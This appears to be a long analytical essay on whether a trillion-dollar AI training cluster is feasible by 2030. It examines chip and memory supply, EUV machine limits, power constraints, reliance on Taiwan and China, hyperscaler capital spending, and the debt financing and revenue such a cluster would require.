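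2. An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
3. A gigawatt therefore keeps about 3.5 EUV machines busy for a year. They cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data center.

The table below applies these figures to three clusters, with facility power at 1.15 times IT power. It assumes about ten finished processors fit on a packaging wafer, which is roughly right for the largest packages TSMC makes in volume.

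| | $1 trillion (25 GW) | 30 GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 22 GW | 26 GW | 87 GW |
| Rubin GPUs | 6.4 million | 7.7 million | 26 million |
| 3-nanometer wafers | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | 4.8 million |
| Months of TSMC's 3-nanometer output | 8 | 10 | 32 |
| Share of a year's 3- and 5-nanometer output | 37% | 44% | 147% |
| DRAM wafers | 3.7 million | 4.4 million | 15 million |
| Share of the world's yearly DRAM output | 15% | 18% | 62% |
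| Months of TSMC's packaging capacity | 7 | 9 | 29 |
| EUV machines busy for a year | 76 | 91 | 304 |

Patel's wafer figure may be too high. It works out to only about five GPUs per 3-nanometer wafer. Aschenbrenner assumed 35 H100s per wafer, and a Rubin GPU has two dies of about the H100's size, so a wafer should yield about 17. At that rate the GPUs alone would need about 17,000 wafers per gigawatt, less than a third of Patel's total. The remaining wafers would have to cover defects and Nvidia's other chips, such as ordinary processors and network switches, which are also moving to 3 nanometers. Defects and these other chips probably wouldn't take twice as many wafers as the GPUs. If Patel's figure is too high, the processors for a trillion-dollar cluster would take less than eight months of output.

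The factory would cost little compared with the cluster. Aschenbrenner put the cost of one of TSMC's largest fabs, which makes 100,000 wafers a month, at about $20 billion. A 3-nanometer fab of that size would probably cost more, but it could make all the processors for a trillion-dollar cluster in a year. Building it in time would be harder than paying for it. A fab that TSMC started in 2027 would open in 2029 or 2030, and its chips would still need to be packaged and installed.

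No developer will get all of TSMC's output, however. If output stayed flat, a developer that secured a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers would need almost three years to collect enough for a trillion-dollar cluster, and it could not use new chips for anything else during that time.

### Two estimates from 2024

Aschenbrenner argued that a year of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer production could already supply the trillion-dollar cluster. The cluster's 100 million H100-equivalents would take about 2.9 million wafers, at 35 H100s per wafer. He estimated TSMC's capacity at 250,000 of these wafers a month, or 3 million a year, so his claim holds on that estimate.

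It also roughly holds for newer chips. At the computing density Meta expects at Hyperion, 100 million H100-equivalents need about 45 gigawatts of IT power. By Patel's figures, the chips for that much power take 2.8 million wafers. But 2.5 million of those have to be 3-nanometer, and TSMC can't run a 3-nanometer design on its 5-nanometer lines, so the cluster would take about 17 months of 3-nanometer output.

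His claim covered only the processors. He called packaging and high-bandwidth memory "key bottlenecks" but expected them to be comparatively easy to scale, because TSMC was already building new packaging plants. He was largely right about packaging, but much too optimistic about memory.

He expected the whole industry's AI chips to need about a quarter of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity in 2026, all of it in 2028 and four times that capacity in 2030. TSMC had roughly doubled in five years, and he thought it would have to expand at least twice as fast. He estimated that the new fabs, memory plants and packaging could cost over $1 trillion, and worried that TSMC might not try to expand that fast.

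In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could devote 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents to a single training run in 2030, with a middle estimate of 100 million. These figures depend on several assumptions.

- TSMC and its competitors would make 10 million to 37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030, of which about 20% would become data center GPUs.
- Production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year, about as fast as packaging and high-bandwidth memory.
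- One developer would own 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training.

The share of wafers that Epoch AI assumed would go to GPUs already looks too low. Nvidia is due to have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Patel's interviewer cited. Epoch AI had calculated that the largest training run could be up to ten times bigger if all capacity at 5 nanometers and below went to GPUs, and the industry has since moved much closer to that allocation.

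The training share now looks too high, since a flagship run uses only about 18% of a fleet at OpenAI's recent proportions. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year from about 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, it will reach 960 million at the end of 2030. A developer with a fifth of them would have about 190 million. At that 18% share, its largest run would use about 35 million, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

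### Supply in 2026

Demand exceeded supply at every major step of chip production in 2026. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that growth was "insane" and that the company was speeding up its expansion. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Aschenbrenner's main doubt was whether TSMC would try to expand, and it now certainly is. It spent about $100 billion on fabs and equipment over the three years to 2025, and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone. Analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Wei said on TSMC's October earnings call that nearly 25 construction projects were under way, according to a transcript by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. An extra 3-nanometer fab in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2028. In Arizona, TSMC has finished building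 its second fab and brought the start of production forward to the third quarter of 2027. Any of these could supply a cluster due in 2030.

Getting a share of chip output depends on ordering early. In 2025 Apple used most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. According to Patel, Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders before Google and Amazon saw how much they would need. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with about a million seventh-generation TPU chips, but when it then asked TSMC for more wafers, TSMC could offer only about 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data and says he isn't certain of the details. If he is right, a developer that waits for proof of its revenue before ordering a trillion dollars' worth of chips will find them already sold.

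Memory is the tightest constraint. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so they had little room for new equipment when AI demand rose. Patel expects no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing output from their existing plants, and Micron has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older chips. Patel estimated that memory would account for about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

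High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse, because a wafer of it holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. AI chips need it because with ordinary DRAM they would spend most of their time waiting for data. A stack of the high-bandwidth memory used in Rubin has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits per second, so it moves about 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge would move about 64 to 128 gigabytes per second.

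Most of the extra memory for AI would otherwise have gone into phones and computers. The price of ordinary DRAM had roughly tripled by March, to about $12 a gigabyte, which adds about $100 to the cost of the memory in an iPhone. SemiAnalysis expected smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 million to 600 million in 2027. This frees proportionally less memory, because most of the lost sales are of cheap phones with little memory.

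Despite these shortages, the world's stock of AI computing is on course to triple in 2026. Some of that growth comes from better chips rather than more wafers, and some from taking manufacturing capacity from phones and computers. Patel argues that little of that capacity is left to take. To keep growing, the industry mostly has to build new fabs.

### How many gigawatts of chips the industry could make in 2030

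Patel expects the main limit to move from fab space in 2026 and 2027 to EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. Chip makers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. He expects ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, those machines could make chips for about 200 gigawatts of new data centers in 2030. Some of them will make chips for phones and computers instead, so the real limit is lower.

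ASML has since announced a faster expansion. In July it planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines a year, and was considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. If capacity then stayed at 110, chip makers would have about 755 machines at the end of 2030, enough for roughly 215 gigawatts a year. ASML would reach 100 machines a year about two years sooner than Patel expected, but the limit for 2030 would rise by less than 10%, because most of the machines in use by then will have been made in earlier years.

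ASML can expand without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). This suggests that suppliers are the harder limit, as Patel argues. In October ASML said its planned capacity would still fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking into further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

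Chips for a cluster that starts work in mid-2030 would come mostly from EUV machines that ASML delivers by the end of 2028, because installing the machines, processing wafers and building servers all take months. Chip makers should have about 535 machines by then, enough to make about 150 gigawatts of chips a year. If half of the machines' time went to AI chips, the industry could make about 76 gigawatts of them in 2029. A trillion-dollar cluster would need 29% of that output, and a 100-gigawatt cluster would need more than all of it.

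There are several ways around the limit, but none looks large enough by 2030 to change the picture for a 100-gigawatt cluster.

ASML is increasing the power of its light source, which lets each machine expose more wafers an hour. Patel left this out of his estimate, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher than he estimated.

**High-NA machines** are newer EUV machines that draw finer patterns. Intel is already using them in volume production of some laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, which is too late to help much.

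Memory makers hope to stack DRAM cells in many layers, so that each EUV exposure yields far more bits. This would require refitting their fabs, and Patel expects it at the end of this decade or early in the next.

TSMC could make AI chips on its 7-nanometer lines, which need little or no EUV. These chips would trail newer ones by more than the difference in arithmetic speed, because a model would have to be split among more of them and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, but at about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack and a tenth of that between racks. Patel says that Blackwell performs about 20 times better than the H100 when serving some large models to users at high speed, even though both chips come from similar manufacturing processes. The gap is probably smaller in training, where no user is waiting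 for each word.

### Will power or chips run out first?

In 2024 both Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. Aschenbrenner explained that smartphones used almost half of leading-edge chips, and phones sit idle most of the time. Moving those wafers to data centers that run around the clock greatly raises electricity demand without requiring any new fabs. The argument was good while there was still phone-chip capacity to shift.

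Patel thinks chips have replaced power as the tighter limit. He says a data center takes less than a year to build and a fab two to three years. Large turbines are scarce, but at least 16 companies make gas-fired generators, including ship engines, whereas there is no substitute for an EUV machine at any price. Even power plants that cost $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of an efficient gas plant, would add only about 10 cents to the $1.40 an hour it costs to own and run an H100.

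Rental prices for old chips support him. If power were the tighter limit, a company with a fixed supply of electricity would replace its H100s with newer chips that do several times more work per watt, and H100 rents would fall. If chips were the tighter limit, it would keep the H100s and buy new chips for new sites, and rents would rise. Patel reports that AI developers have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with about $2 when the chips were new. This evidence is limited because it comes from a few private deals during a surge in demand, and because replacing chips takes time.

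Other evidence from early 2026 is mixed. Google was filling data centers with Nvidia's GPUs because it couldn't get enough of its own TPUs, which suggests a shortage of chips. But several cloud companies were also behind on deliveries because their data centers were late. The best test over the next two years will be whether finished chips sit in warehouses for lack of power or powered buildings stand empty for lack of chips. If chip makers start canceling orders for EUV machines while turbine makers remain sold out, that would also favor the older view that power is the tighter limit.

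The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Patel's limit applies to all the AI chips made worldwide in a year, most of which will be spread across many sites and countries. A trillion-dollar cluster would take about 14% of the EUV capacity available in 2029, but more than half of the growth in American AI power capacity that EPRI expects between 2025 and 2030. Power is therefore still the tighter limit for one very large American cluster. Memory probably limits the industry's total growth until about 2028, and EUV machines may limit it after that.

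### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Patel estimates that losing Taiwan's fabs would cut the world's yearly production of AI chips to 10 or 20 gigawatts, nearly all from Intel and Samsung. A trillion-dollar cluster would then need one to two years of the industry's entire output. Existing data centers would keep running, so a developer that already had its chips would gain a large advantage over those still waiting.

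Flying TSMC's engineers out wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because they would have to build new fabs elsewhere, and chip-making machines contain chips from Taiwan.

TSMC plans to build 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six overseas. *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company would add $100 billion to its American investment, and Wei said in October that it was evaluating sites in Texas. TSMC has also discussed working with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC runs any shared plant. Musk wants Terafab to make a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but would struggle to develop a manufacturing process from scratch.

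Aschenbrenner thought the location of chip factories mattered less than the location of data centers, and compared foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits. He suggested putting new factories in Japan and South Korea, where they are easier to build than in the United States. The comparison is weaker for a cluster that takes four years to fill, because a blockade in the second year would leave the owner with half a cluster and no way to buy the rest.

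American developers' supply chain also includes China. Victory Giant, a Chinese company, is one of the largest makers of Nvidia's circuit boards, and Patel says that many or all such boards come from China. Other countries can make circuit boards more easily than 3-nanometer chips, but replacing a major supplier would still delay deliveries.

### China's separate supply chain

American export rules have cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC, and ASML sells no EUV machines to China. Chinese fabs make their best AI chips at about 7 nanometers, using older deep ultraviolet lithography machines to expose the same layer several times. Most of those machines also come from ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by joining two dies in one package.

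Patel expects China to make its own deep ultraviolet machines by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, though he calls that number a shot in the dark. ASML plans to make about 130 of its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027. Patel also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many. ASML needed five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production.

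A Chinese trillion-dollar cluster by 2030 is therefore very unlikely. Huawei and its suppliers would have to make many more chips for the same computing power, and those chips would need far more electricity, although China can provide it more easily than the United States. A Chinese cluster is more plausible by 2035, when China might have a complete domestic supply chain and more factories than its rivals, while American developers would still depend on parts from the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

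## Who could pay for it?

One of the largest technology companies could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster if it put nearly all its investment into the project for four or five years. Amazon expects to make about $220 billion in capital investments in 2026, and at that pace its spending would total a trillion dollars in about four and a half years. But that money also has to pay for Amazon's other businesses and its cloud customers' data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have more reason to want the cluster but much less money, so they would have to rent it from companies that borrow to build it. The yearly cost would be roughly $240 billion, about three times what Anthropic now earns. A 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $4 trillion at today's prices, and no company is close to affording that.

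### What the largest companies spend

Aschenbrenner expected the whole industry to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, rising to $8 trillion in 2030. His figure for 2026 was too low. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

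Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, which also sells non-AI computing. Even if a third of the four companies' spending were unrelated to AI, the rest would still roughly match Aschenbrenner's figure for the entire industry. TrendForce also counts Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects all nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

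The companies are less specific about 2027, when Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them that year. Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports a similar forecast from S&P Global Ratings. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion in 2027, and that forecast still looks good.

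The outlook seems much worse for the years after that. S&P Global Market Intelligence, which collects analysts' forecasts, expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects about $770 billion for the hyperscalers in 2026. That leaves about $5 trillion for 2027 to 2030, an average of $1.26 trillion a year, so these analysts expect spending to level off soon after 2027.

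| Period | Aschenbrenner, whole AI industry | Actual plans and later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 billion | $720–740 billion (four companies), $957 billion (nine) |
| 2027 | over $1 trillion | about $1 trillion (four), over $1.5 trillion (nine) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | no firm plans |
| 2026 to 2030 in total | about $15.5 trillion | $5.8 trillion (five companies) |

The $15.5 trillion total assumes that investment doubles every year, as Aschenbrenner's table implies. Analysts have repeatedly forecast too little spending. S&P's total was $5.3 trillion as recently as August. Between August 2025 and February 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of what the 14 largest data center operators would spend in 2027 by 56%, according to Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026). But their forecasts would still have to be too low by a factor of two or three for Aschenbrenner's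 total to be right.

Split evenly among the five companies, $5.8 trillion is about $1.2 trillion each over five years. Each could therefore expect to spend about as much on everything it builds as a single trillion-dollar cluster would cost.

### Their own cash is running out

Until recently these companies paid for most of the build-out from their own earnings. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure. For Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together, it fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it was stockpiling TPU systems to sell and paid a European fine.

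The forecasts have worsened through the year. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure at the five largest hyperscalers was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In September, Arete Research expected capital expenditure to consume nearly all operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). By late October, analysts forecast that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow in 2026, 2027 and 2028. After that month's results, they raised their three-year forecasts by $189 billion for capital expenditure but only $102 billion for operating cash flow.

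S&P still contrasts the boom with the dot-com bubble, saying companies have paid for this one out of cash flow instead of debt. If its numbers are right, that contrast is fading, since any further increase in spending has to come from borrowing, selling shares or someone else's balance sheet.

Shareholders have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, erasing about $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) attributes part of the fall to slower growth in Google's search business. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Its free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft's shares rose.

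Google has already committed to spend more than a trillion dollars. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. But these commitments cover several years of chips, energy and capacity, including equipment that Google will sell or rent to others.

Even Meta, with its large advertising income, now uses outside funding for some of its largest sites. It is putting up 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029.

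### How outside money enters

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was then under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion in loans for the project, more than five times that revenue. Most of the loans are for computers, and Anthropic borrowed almost none of the money directly.

1. Anthropic agrees to lease Google's TPU systems for five years.
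2. A company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo lead the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. Financiers call such a company a special-purpose vehicle. It keeps the lease, the racks and the debt in one place, so lenders know exactly what they are lending against.
3. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages, as racks arrive. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
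4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPU systems, can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders. Broadcom then makes up the remaining losses on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise in the last step is a backstop. Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults, but the promise lets lenders rely on a company with a long record of profits. The debt comes in three classes, and lenders in the first two are repaid before those in the third.

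| Class of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Treasuries yield about 4%, the average rate is about 6%. Paying 8.5% on all of the debt would cost almost $900 million a year more at the start. The backstop could be saving at most that much, because the B lenders also charge extra for being repaid last.

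The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies borrowed the money to build the five data centers, which they will rent to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site in New York, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. In return, it received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, which suggests that lenders see real risks despite Google's support, perhaps including construction delays.

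### Twenty times larger

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast leading developers expand their computing power. The evidence supports this for projects costing tens of billions of dollars. Lenders agreed to much of the debt for these projects before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and they would presumably lend more now that the company is much larger.

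A trillion dollars is twenty times as much. Only $4.5 billion of the equipment debt in this deal, or 13%, is backed by Anthropic and the racks alone. At the same proportions, a trillion-dollar cluster would need a chip supplier to guarantee up to $580 billion of equipment debt, and someone else to back the buildings. Few companies could make a guarantee that large and have lenders trust it.

The guarantors would also probably get into trouble at the same time as the borrower. If Anthropic couldn't pay because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would be losing chip sales and Google would be losing cloud customers. The racks would be worth less too, since chips would no longer be scarce. Broadcom could absorb the loss on one $35 billion deal, but with twenty such deals, lenders would have to ask whether the backstop was worth much when they needed it.

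Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the first deal as the start of a platform that will support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the computers alone would cost about $690 billion, and the buildings would bring the total to around $900 billion. That is close to the price of a trillion-dollar cluster, but the money would be spread across several developers and many sites. If most of those deals go through and the borrowers keep up their payments, lenders will seem much more likely to finance the cluster.

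### What the developers earn and spend

Lenders ultimately depend on the developers' revenue, which has grown fast. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026). Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's during 2026.

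| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 | nearly $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Computing costs | about $50 billion in 2026 | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |
| Growth in computing costs | threefold a year | fourfold a year |
| Recent quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |

Annualized revenue scales a recent month or so of sales up to a full year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The computing figures for Anthropic and both growth rates come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony. The loss figures come from the Financial Times,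 as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

Anthropic takes in about $2 for every dollar it spends on computing. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The third-quarter figures give a ratio of about 1.7, though they may not include quite the same costs.

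OpenAI is further from covering its own costs. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, far above earlier forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February, OpenAI told investors that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and in July it raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). It expected to spend about $278 billion more than it brought in between 2026 and 2030.

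Anthropic's commitments are as large. By the end of September it had committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Most of this is rent, and the commitments run to 2045. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year on average. That is less than half the yearly cost of a trillion-dollar cluster, and it has to cover inference as well as training.

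Anthropic owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The companies that own the chips and buildings carry the debt for them. Anthropic also plans to lease more directly through Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the sites. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years.

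Selling shares can't replace this borrowing. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would pay for about 8% of the cluster. The offering does make Anthropic safer to lend to, because the company can now raise money by selling more shares, and it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

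### The revenue a trillion dollars would need

The revenue needed depends on how long the chips last, what it costs to run the site and what return investors want. If an owner wants to recover a cost C over n years with a yearly return of r, it has to collect

yearly payment = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

Suppose that two-thirds of the trillion dollars goes on computers that last five years, and the rest on land, buildings and equipment that last 20 years. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10% a year.

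1. Recovering $670 billion over five years takes about $177 billion a year.
2. Recovering $330 billion over 20 years takes about $39 billion a year.
3. Epoch AI puts running costs at $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt. A trillion dollars buys about 22 gigawatts of IT power, so running it costs about $20 billion a year.

The total is about $235 billion a year, and revenue must be higher because the developer also has to pay its staff and other costs. Anthropic was still losing a little money while earning about $1.70 to $2 for each dollar it spent on computing, so $2 is a reasonable guess at what a developer needs to make a modest profit.

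| Life of computers | Return | Yearly cost of the cluster | Revenue needed at $2 per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 6% | $170 billion | $340 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $235 billion | $470 billion |
| 3 years | 15% | $365 billion | $730 billion |

The $470 billion in the middle row is nearly six times Anthropic's annualized revenue. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level around the spring of 2029. The 6% return in the first row is what lenders now accept on backed loans to Anthropic, and it would be optimistic for a project this size.

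Investors have been counting on numbers like these. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion was justified only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. The stock market now values the company much more highly. If Anthropic meets those expectations, it could just about afford a trillion dollars' worth of computing.

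But that would be all of the developer's computing, and a training cluster earns nothing directly, because other chips serve the customers. At OpenAI's recent proportions, the developer's whole fleet would be worth about $5.7 trillion and would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. That is more than 4% of the American economy, and several times what any forecast based on current sales would support. A developer could afford it only if AI took over a good part of white-collar work, for which Aschenbrenner estimates employers worldwide pay tens of trillions of dollars a year.

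By the same method, a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $940 billion a year to own and run, before the developer paid anyone's salary.

### When the leading developers run out of room

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can no longer outgrow everyone else, according to Josh You of Epoch AI. To keep up fourfold growth from then on, the industry would have to install about four times as much new computing each year as the year before. Chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3), though Josh You says only that it would have to more than double. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year gives $8 trillion in 2030, which is Aschenbrenner's figure, and tripling gives $27 trillion. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's output, so $8 trillion would be around 7% of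 it and $27 trillion nearly a quarter.

You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. That seems right, but the timing is also a problem, because chip makers and builders need the money a few years before the growth that would justify it.

The argument is about keeping up the pace, though, which a trillion-dollar cluster doesn't require. If the industry's spending rose to $1.5 trillion in 2027 and stayed there, it would total $6 trillion by the end of 2030, and the cluster would take a sixth of that. Flat spending would also keep adding to the world's stock of chips for years, as You points out, and the chips would keep improving. But a developer could no longer grow by renting chips that less ambitious companies had been using. It would have to outbid direct rivals for them.

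The spare room may also last longer than You expects, since OpenAI's own plans for 2027 imply slightly slower growth than before.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Many of the analysts' worries arise because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services at the end of June. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers a few months later were more than 80 times as large. About 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use.

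Anthropic warned investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. It is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. These contracts make revenue more predictable but lower the margin on each sale. PitchBook estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less with a gross margin below 35%.

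Cloud companies that specialize in AI face the same problem. According to Arnold, the leases they signed with hyperscalers in the six months to March 2026 could be worth more than $100 billion and mostly run for five years. The sites last much longer, so the owners will lose money if nobody renews. Arnold also sees reason for optimism because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had gross margins of 30% to 40%, which suggests they can sell AI services at a profit.

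Lenders also worry that chips will become obsolete quickly and that the business depends on a few large customers. In a sponsored article in The Information, executives from companies that rent out chips disputed both points. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that much older Nvidia chips still earn strong returns well beyond their expected lives. Charles Fisher of Lambda said that his company has more than 10,000 customers on its public cloud, but they bring in only about a third of its revenue. These companies rely on borrowing, so they have a strong incentive to reassure lenders. Robbins's evidence also comes from a time when chips were scarce. More recently, The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, it will undermine the assumed life of the computers, which is the most important assumption in the revenue estimate.

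Critics also point out that the same money often circulates among the same companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing, buy its models and compete with it. Such deals can be sound, since a supplier has good reasons to help a growing customer. But they make demand look more independent of the suppliers' own investment than it is, and losses at one company would spread quickly to the others.

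Demand, however, is still strong. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand exceeded supply, and the company spent less than planned because of delays at outside data centers. The critics' case is stronger for the late 2020s than for 2026, because a trillion-dollar cluster would need demand to stay ahead of supply for most of a decade.

### Railways, telecoms and Apollo

Aschenbrenner defended his totals by comparing them with earlier investment booms. The table shows each as a share of one year's GDP, assuming current US GDP of about $30 trillion.

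| Investment | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1841 to 1850 | about 4% on average |
| All AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | about 3% of US GDP |
| US spending on computing infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.4% |
| Apollo program, peak year | 0.8% |
| A trillion-dollar cluster built over four years | 0.8% |
| Telecom networks, 1996 to 2001 | about 0.5% of today's US GDP |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
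| Aschenbrenner's industry total for 2030 | about 26% of today's US GDP |

The American economy has borne burdens comparable to a trillion-dollar cluster before. One company would have to spend as large a share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, and do so for four years. According to Epoch AI, American spending on computing infrastructure had passed that share by early 2026, after doubling from 0.7% of GDP.

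The $8 trillion for 2030 has no peacetime precedent in the United States. Aschenbrenner notes that China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, but that figure covers all investment in the country, including roads, factories and housing. He also cites the Second World War, when the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP, and Britain and Japan over 100%.

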